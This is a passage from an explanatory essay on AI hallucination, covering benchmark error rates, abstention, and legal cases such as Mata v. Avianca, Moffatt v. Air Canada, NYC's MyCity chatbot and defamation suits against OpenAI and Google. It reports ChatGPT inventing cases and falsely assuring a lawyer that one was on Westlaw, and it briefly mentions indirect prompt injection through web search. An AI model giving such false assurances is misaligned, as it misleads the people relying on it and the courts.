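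In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) raise an objection that does not rely on abstention. They accept the diagonal proof but point out that infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that failed on every question longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many questions, and no user would notice. They prove that the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data, suitable algorithms and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be. But the theorem does not show that anybody can collect enough data, and the data will not include facts that nobody wrote down.

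These results are compatible, and none predicts a product's error rate. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) addresses a more useful question: how many questions can a system answer correctly if it must never hallucinate? The database-and-calculator system passes the test for truthfulness but would make a poor chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds the same trade-off for text in general, in which a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to cover the full range of valid output. Hallucination therefore remains unsolved for general chatbots, whether or not it can be eliminated in principle.

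### What abstention and retrieval achieve

A model often contains some information about whether it is guessing. When it has learned a fact, it tends to give the same answer each time, while invented answers vary. Kalai and colleagues applied a simple check based on this pattern to four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers in the table follow from the accuracy and net scores that Kalai and colleagues reported.

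| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also reduced the share of right answers by 3 to 13 percentage points, and it needs three runs of the model instead of one. It can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. For GPT-5, it cut wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by 7, which is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good. But a developer judged on accuracy alone would reject the check for all four models, because each gave fewer right answers with it.

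Training can also make a model abstain more often, and the difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini shows how large the effect can be. But as OpenAI noted in 2022, a more cautious model declines questions it could have answered. Further training on facts is less dependable. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on new information at first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

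With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents, or the web, and adds what it finds to the model's input. This helps with facts that appeared once in the training data or not at all, and it gives the system something to check an answer against. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document in its input.

Retrieval has reduced errors but not eliminated them. Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Their article appeared in 2025, and the models available to such tools have improved a great deal since, so the figures describe an earlier generation. They are still evidence that adding search did not make a legal tool reliable.

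No newer public test of the same products seems to exist. The closest is a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs on general AI models. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The standard is sensible for legal work, but the scores don't measure how often a particular research product misleads a lawyer.

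Retrieval can fail in two obvious ways. If the search doesn't find the answer, a model trained on right-or-wrong tests may still guess, because those tests reward guessing. The model may also misreport a document that the search correctly found. The legal database Lexis now has a category for this second kind of error, in which a real case appears with a fictional holding (the legal rule the court supposedly laid down). Searching the web also exposes the model to indirect prompt injection.

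### Error rates in late 2026

OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 2% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, compared with 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that the rates had been 4.2% and 12.2% earlier that afternoon. OpenAI said it had fixed the numbers to reflect its best estimate of how the available models perform. It later changed the rate again. Both sets of figures show a large improvement over the older model, but Astra's rate halved within hours, so it depends heavily on how OpenAI measures it.

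An independent benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining does not change the score. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore one point, or *t* = 0.5. In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

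The benchmark also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not the share of all answers that are wrong. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones and rounded.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Unanswered or partly answered | about 37% | about 10% |
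| Published net score | 54 | 46 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 11% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 is better on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer lost 3 points, as it does at *t* = 0.75, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon a score of about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. Claude Fable 5.1 might abstain more often if its instructions included such a penalty.

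A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it can have answered at most 48% of the questions correctly. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. It must have declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right.

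Models have improved quickly over the past year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, giving almost as many wrong answers as right ones. By spring 2026 the best reported score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis then dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 54 probably understates the improvement.

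The benchmark contains hard questions on purpose, so these percentages are not the chance that a chatbot's next answer is wrong. Many everyday requests concern well-known facts or a document the user has supplied. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is wrong on 22% of hard questions and 0.5% of easy ones. If 5% of a user's questions are hard, about 1.6% of the answers will be wrong. If 20% are hard, as they might be for a specialist, 4.8% will be wrong.

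Long answers, however, are more likely to contain a false statement. Each benchmark question tests a single fact, but a legal memo or a biography may contain dozens. If each of 50 statements has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 39%.

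## Invented citations in court filings

A legal brief may cite dozens of earlier decisions, and its argument can fail if some of them do not exist. Courts often investigate such errors and publish their findings, so invented citations are probably the best-documented harm from hallucination.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had about 30 years' experience, but in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used.

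According to Judge Castel in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz next told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, rather than asking whether it does. ChatGPT made the argument without citing any cases. When Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up.

Six of the decisions he cited did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real judges and had a docket number and a citation to a real volume of law reports. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion began as a claim over one man's death and turned into a complaint by another man, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. It also cited other cases that did not exist.

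Schwartz found two of ChatGPT's other cases in his firm's research service. He also looked up *Varghese*, could not find it, and relied on it anyway. It is unclear whether he made these checks before the first filing in March or before a second one in April. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

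On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca neither withdrew the filing nor explained it. When the court ordered them to produce the decisions, LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on holiday, and then submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz did not admit until 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT.

He testified that he had thought ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". When he couldn't find a case, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access: "I just never thought it could be made up." He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, but this was not an independent check because ChatGPT had made up the case. It answered that the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main US legal databases.

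On 22 June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He found that both men had acted in bad faith because they had avoided confirming what they had good reason to suspect and had then misled the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's March brief.

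Castel's ruling caused a smaller problem. He attached the fake *Varghese* opinion as an appendix, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both imported the opinion's full text and added links to the citations in it. Within days they replaced the text with an image. Three years later, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, as a warning.

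### What the count of cases measures

*Mata* was the first such case to attract wide attention, but *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, lists four slightly earlier ones from Brazil, Australia, England and the US state of Maine. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches in Paris, began collecting the cases because he had told his students about hallucination but had no figures on how common it was.

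The database has grown quickly. It held 116 cases on 25 May 2025, according to Willison's blog post *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 by late December, about 90% of them from that year. In June 2026, AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* put the total at 1,600 cases from 35 countries. The latest figure is 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, taken from the database's website by Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. The United States accounts for 1,492 of them.

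Charlotin's database lists decisions, not filings. It includes cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. A single decision may deal with twenty false citations, and the database misses any that nobody notices.

Some invented citations go unnoticed for a while. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration case before the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the government's lawyers did not point out that two of the cases cited by the opposing lawyer were fake. The court later found five more invented citations in two other appeals by that lawyer.

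The growth also partly reflects how Charlotin collects the cases. On 25 May 2025 the database had 20 decisions from that month. By 9 June it had 39 from May, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Decisions from the last days of May account for some of the increase, but people probably also reported earlier ones late. The database depends on such reports, and publicity brings in more of them.

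Better detection and wider use of AI can raise the count even if AI-assisted briefs become more reliable. Suppose lawyers file ten times as many of these briefs as a year ago, the share containing an invented case has halved, and courts catch twice as large a share of the inventions. The number of decisions would still rise tenfold. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs are filed, so the database can't provide an error rate.

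It is hard to tell whether the problem is still accelerating. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that he was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. The published totals imply that he added about five a day both from then until mid-May 2026 and from mid-May to October. That looks like a plateau, but Charlotin also said that keeping up the database was starting to feel like "a bit too much", so the rate may be limited by the time he has. Vaquill AI's breakdown of US cases involving lawyers shows continued growth, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

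Other counts at least confirm the scale. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases. UNC Law Library found 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw that carried the publisher's warning about suspect citations.

### Who files them, and how they explain it

By Vaquill AI's count, 885 of the US entries (59%) involve only people representing themselves, and 587 (39%) involve lawyers.

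In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and public bodies involved were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, about half of which involved ChatGPT. Six involved Westlaw's AI tools, so paying for a specialist product did not always prevent the problem.

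It is easy to infer too much from the 90% figure for small firms. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and she did not compare the number of cases with the number of lawyers in firms of each size. Large firms may also have more people to catch a fake citation before it reaches the court.

A few entries in the database concern judges. In one, dated January 2026, from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, Charlotin records four fabricated decisions and lists a judge as the user of the AI. In the United States, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised two judges for publishing faulty rulings, according to Bloomberg Government. Invented law may do more harm in a ruling than in a brief, because no opponent is there to check it and later readers have good reason to trust it.

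Lawyers' explanations have changed since *Mata*. Schwartz said that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. Later lawyers more often denied using AI or blamed something else:

- In *LNU v. Blanche*, two lawyers attributed the fake cases to typing or copying errors. One of these "errors" would have had to turn *Lai v. Holder* (2014) into *Lay v. Holder* (2013), with a different volume and page number.
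- In Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a decision of another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, a lawyer said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the free sites she named and found none of the false quotations there.
- In Louisiana, a clerk caught invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, AFP reported.

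In several cases, the person who signed the filing had trusted someone else's research. LoDuca trusted Schwartz. In *LNU v. Blanche*, law graduates without a licence wrote the briefs, and the lawyers did not normally check their citations. The lawyers told the court that the firm had banned AI, but a ban does little if nobody reads the cited cases. Pfefferkorn gives heavy caseloads, illness and caring duties as reasons lawyers at small firms fail to check. These problems are much older than ChatGPT, which can save such lawyers time but can also lead them to make new kinds of mistakes.

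### How courts have responded

The leading English judgment is Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent decisions in a homeless man's claim for housing. She said she had dragged one of them from her own list of cases. An earlier judge had rejected this explanation because a non-existent case could hardly have got onto such a list. She denied using AI for research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The earlier judge had ordered her and the charity that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

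In the second case, the client had done the legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error*. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator. It decided against contempt proceedings for the barrister, partly because she was so junior, according to Bristows' *Divisional Court delivers stark warning on AI use*.

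Sharp wrote that professional bodies had been publishing warnings since 2023 and that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. She wanted heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had. She said public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient penalty. In the worst cases, where a lawyer deliberately deceives the court, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

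American courts disagree about whether they need new rules. The Fifth Circuit considered making everyone who files a document certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea because existing rules already required accuracy. The Florida Supreme Court, however, amended its rules in May 2026 to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate.

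A signed certificate may not be enough to make lawyers check their citations. In *Mata*, LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that his filing was true and correct, without reading any of the cases in it. A certificate may be more useful for people without a lawyer, who might learn from it that they need to check.

Penalties have risen, though most are still modest. Vaquill AI found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Bloomberg Government reported that the biggest awards come when opponents ask to be paid for the time they spent exposing the fakes, such as the $59,500 that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay.

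Some courts have done more than impose fines. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Their firm must also certify its filings for two years. In a Mississippi case in which both sides had cited invented decisions, the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Some penalties can hurt the client as well as the lawyer. A New York judge ended a case as a sanction, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

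Both the Fifth and the Ninth Circuit indicated that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had promptly admitted what had happened. Much of the punishment in these cases is therefore for the cover-up, and its size is a poor measure of the harm the hallucination did.

### Whether the harm was avoidable

Under the knowledge test, the failure in *Mata* was clearly unsolved. If ChatGPT had come with a reliable remedy for hallucination, Schwartz would have received real cases or been told that there were none, but no such remedy existed in March 2023.

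The result of the decision test is equally clear, because Schwartz had a specific alternative. He could have looked up each case and left out any he could not find. He knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. He had even looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, so he only had to leave it out. This check would probably get a 3 under the NCSC's scoring, the lowest possible total, because it costs almost nothing, every lawyer knows how to do it, and it is technically trivial.

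Schwartz should have known to check his citations even if he knew nothing about hallucination, because court rules already required a reasonable inquiry before filing, whatever the source of the research. The Ninth Circuit wrote that lawyers break the rules by signing and filing a false citation, not by using AI to draft it. The duty to read the cases protects a court against careless colleagues, dishonest clients and undiscovered software failures.

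But checking that a real case supports the argument takes much longer. If a brief cites 30 decisions and a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, spending a minute looking up each decision costs $150. Spending 20 minutes reading each one takes ten hours and costs $3,000, as much as the median penalty. Fines alone therefore give an overworked lawyer little reason to read the cases, though suspension and bad publicity may give more.

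The slower check is also becoming more important. According to Elrod, the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Specialist legal tools make such errors too. In *LNU v. Blanche*, one brief cited a real decision as if it addressed whether judges should believe an asylum seeker whose story contains small translation errors, but the decision was about a late request to reopen a case. A careful reader would notice this. The Ninth Circuit warned that other misreadings are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning, and it considers them more dangerous in the long run than invented cases. Software that checks citations can help, but Charlotin, who is testing such a tool, told AFP he could not guarantee that it would make no mistakes.

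Lawyers still have to do this reading, because it was part of their job before AI. They can avoid the harm this way, but it takes up much of the time that AI seemed to save.

People who represent themselves have a better excuse than lawyers. They can use the same free websites to check whether a case exists, but only if they know that a chatbot might have invented it. Judging whether a real decision supports their argument takes legal training, and they may not have access to a good database. Even the law firm in *Mata* subscribed to neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis. Courts seem to recognise the difference, since many of the entries from January 2026 that involved self-represented people ended with only a warning.

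Telling these people not to use AI would also have a downside. Pfefferkorn notes that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so without a chatbot they may make no legal argument at all, and Charlotin thinks that AI has improved access to justice despite the invented cases. A chatbot that looked up every citation before displaying it would probably help them more than another rule requiring them to check. It would catch most invented cases, but not real ones that it described wrongly.

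## Air Canada's chatbot and legal responsibility for false answers

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what a chatbot tells them, but an airline's customers do not. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on who should bear the loss when a customer acts on a chatbot's false answer.

### The bereavement fare

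Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the lower price within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply also linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not consider such requests once the trip was over.

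Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, one home for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late applications. Moffatt applied on 17 November and sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply the following February. A representative admitted that the reply had contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay.

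Moffatt brought a claim without a lawyer. Christopher Rivers, who decided it, treated it as negligent misrepresentation and found all five required elements: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and Moffatt lost money as a result. Air Canada objected that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

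Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's, although many accounts report that Air Canada used it. The chatbot was part of the website, so Air Canada was responsible for its answers to customers.

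The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The calculation contains two C$10 errors, both in the airline's favour. Based on the fares and taxes listed in the decision, the damages should have been C$670.88.

The finding of negligence was based on little evidence, mainly because Air Canada supplied so little. It did not produce the contract terms it relied on, and it gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, points out that the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot. That evidence could have shown that the airline took reasonable care even though the answer was wrong.

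### Probably not a hallucination

People often cite *Moffatt* as a case about AI hallucination, but the decision does not establish that a language model was involved. Rivers described the chatbot only as an automated system that responds to a person's input. The exchange took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but that does not rule out a language model, because companies were already building products on GPT-3. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* provides better evidence. It reports that an Air Canada spokesperson said the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The tribunal never tested that statement, but the airline had little obvious reason to make it up after losing the case.

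The chatbot may have matched keywords in a customer's question to prewritten replies. In that case, the error could have come from an inaccurate or outdated script, as the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests. If so, Air Canada could have prevented the harm easily and reliably by comparing the script with its own policy page and correcting it, whereas advances in language model research would not have helped Moffatt.

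*Moffatt* helps show how a tribunal may treat a company whose chatbot misinforms a customer, but it does not bind other courts and is not good evidence of harm from hallucination.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, certainly used a language model. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules, and promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages. On 29 March 2024 the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It told them they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

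City officials already knew that such errors were possible. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot's page carried a note that it might occasionally produce incorrect content. At a panel that March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." Rakesh Malhotra, whose company helped build the chatbot, told the panel that the question in every conversation with Kim's team had been "How do we get to yes?"

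The report also gave the city a list of specific errors. Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix them. The city added a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But the chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and apparently limited the questions it would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it was offline by 4 February, 22 months after its errors were first reported.

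Neither article names a business or worker harmed by the chatbot, so the reporters' tests are a demonstration, not an incident. Harm could still have gone unreported, because a waiter whose employer started taking a share of the tips would have had no way of knowing that the employer had relied on a chatbot's answer.

Nobody could have made the chatbot reliable on every question in 2024. But the city could have displayed the official text whenever somebody asked about tips, cash or vouchers, or taken the chatbot down until it was properly tested. By April 2024, the city knew the chatbot gave false answers and chose to keep it online.

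### Deloitte's refund

The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that enforces its rules for welfare recipients. The final report, dated July 2025, credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she had not written. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and cited it in support of a software design principle, although the article argued against placing excessive conditions on welfare. Letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that a welfare academic noticed the errors and that a journalist asked about them on 22 August.

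Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool built on OpenAI models to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They had given the software the complete list of sources, but it still produced false references. Deloitte had trained all the staff involved in the technology's limits and in checking its output against the originals. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output but missed some of the errors.

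Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive in Australia gave a less flattering account in an apology to the department, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This explanation is more damaging than the first because skipping a check is a bad decision, whereas missing some errors during a check shows only that the safeguard is limited.

The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but nobody had told it about the citations. It asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) gives the price of the whole report in US dollars. Deloitte maintained the errors did not affect its findings.

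The department did not have to prove negligence, because the final payment was for a report that met professional standards, and this one did not, whatever had caused the errors. So a contract can make a company responsible for a known defect even if nobody can remove it. People without a contract with the company usually need another legal basis for a claim.

### Reasonable care when a defect cannot be removed

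Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality. A precaution is necessary if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

In the invented example of the support chatbot, a human check costs $1 per answer. If an error costs $40, the check prevents an average loss of $0.18 per answer, so a company that skips it is not negligent. If an error costs $400, the check prevents an average loss of $1.80, and the company should pay for it. The formula counts everyone's losses, including the $360 per error that the company could leave its customers to bear. Judges rarely have exact figures, but they often weigh the same three factors.

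Foreseeability is easy to prove when a failure is already documented. Once OpenAI had listed false answers as ChatGPT's first limitation, neither it nor its business customers could plausibly claim not to have foreseen them. But this only establishes that they had to take care, and a claimant still has to identify something a careful company would have done differently.

Under product liability law in many American states, somebody who claims that a product has a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A model that never hallucinates is not a reasonable alternative if nobody knows how to build one that is still useful. A shop's chatbot that displays the returns policy instead of paraphrasing it would be a much more convincing alternative. However, it is disputed whether a chatbot's answers count as a product.

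Some products are dangerous however carefully a company makes them. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US courts follow, gave the rabies vaccine as an example in 1965. The vaccine could cause serious harm, but rabies kills, so a manufacturer that prepared the vaccine properly and gave an adequate warning was not strictly liable. A developer could make a similar argument about hallucination. The argument is strongest when the injured person is a user who saw the warning and benefited from the chatbot, and much weaker when the chatbot falsely accuses somebody who has never used it.

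### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains Cason's three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters suffered no damage.

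The argument about fault came close to the question of whether releasing a product with a known but unsolved failure is negligent in itself. According to the ABA Journal, Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others". Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise a developer would face strict liability for every false statement, however much care it took.

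Her answer is persuasive as far as it goes, but Walters gave her little else to consider. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not challenge an OpenAI expert who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. He might have argued, for example, that ChatGPT should not accuse a named person of a crime without a source it had checked. A court would then have had to consider how burdensome this would be and how many false accusations it would prevent.

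The facts also explain much of the difference from *Moffatt*:

| | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | *Walters v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the answer | The claimant, a customer of the defendant | A journalist, not the claimant |
| Did that person believe it? | Yes, and bought tickets | No, and knew within 90 minutes that it was false |
| Warnings | None in evidence | Several, which the journalist had seen |
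| Evidence of the company's care | None | Expert evidence that the claimant did not challenge |
| Financial loss | C$650.88 | None |

Goldman considers Walters' case so weak that he sees only limited lessons in the ruling. He also notes that judging OpenAI by industry standards is a problem because a company of its size largely sets them. Smaller developers may find them harder to meet.

The warnings may also carry less weight in future. Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that as chatbots become more accurate and familiar, people will treat their answers as authoritative despite any disclaimers. Riehl was suspicious partly because he had seen ChatGPT invent things before. Users of a model that is wrong much less often have less reason for suspicion, so they are more likely to believe each remaining error.

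### Two defamation rulings from 2026

A German court gave much less weight to users' ability to check. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, had described a Munich publishing company as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps. The summary had confused the publisher with other companies that really were dubious. On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

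German courts had protected search engines from most liability for the pages they list, because the internet would be unusable without them and they can't check every page. The Munich judges decided that this protection did not cover the summaries. Google's AI had combined several pages into a new statement, and none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies. Google could have compared the summary with those pages. People could also search the internet without AI summaries.

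Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that people are not normally excused for a statement just because others could disprove it. They also noted that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every source. Rivers reasoned similarly about Air Canada's website, and the same reasoning applies to any company that advertises a chatbot as a convenient source of answers and then tells users not to rely on it.

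The ruling conflicts with *Walters* less directly than it may seem to, because the publisher wanted an order to stop, not compensation, and German law does not require fault for such an order. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the result as "the accountability we need". *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google announced an appeal. The ruling was not yet final in June.

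The publisher had complained to Google on 2 February. A search eight days later still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the ruling, searches produced a different summary, which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with one of the dubious companies. Google could not guarantee that its AI would never defame anybody, but this error was evidently correctable.

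Notice of a specific error also matters in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court case. Robert Starbuck, an American activist, lists 22 false statements that Google's AI products allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault. He had first complained publicly in December 2023, and Google's legal department received two letters from him shortly before the alleged statements.

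On 24 July 2026 the court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. Google relied on *Walters* and its own disclaimers. The court replied that the Georgia judge in *Walters* had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while it did not yet know which warnings users had seen in this case. It also said that Starbuck's letters made his case different from *Walters*.

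The decision establishes only that Starbuck's claim is possible, because at this stage a Delaware court must accept a claimant's allegations as true. Some of the allegations look weak. One is that Google's AI admitted giving false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. A language model does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, so this figure may well be another hallucination. The court noted Google's objection but would not rule the figure out before seeing evidence.

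In both cases, Google already knew that its AI would sometimes make false statements about people. After the complaint, it also knew, or could have checked, that the AI was making a particular false statement about a particular person. Developers cannot yet eliminate such errors in general, but they can often act on a specific one, for example by blocking answers on the subject. Such a block is imperfect, since a model can make the same accusation in other words, and it may also stop harmless answers about people with the same name. Even so, a developer that does nothing after a specific complaint is in a much weaker position than one that is sued over an error it has never heard of.

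### The EU's defence for undiscoverable defects

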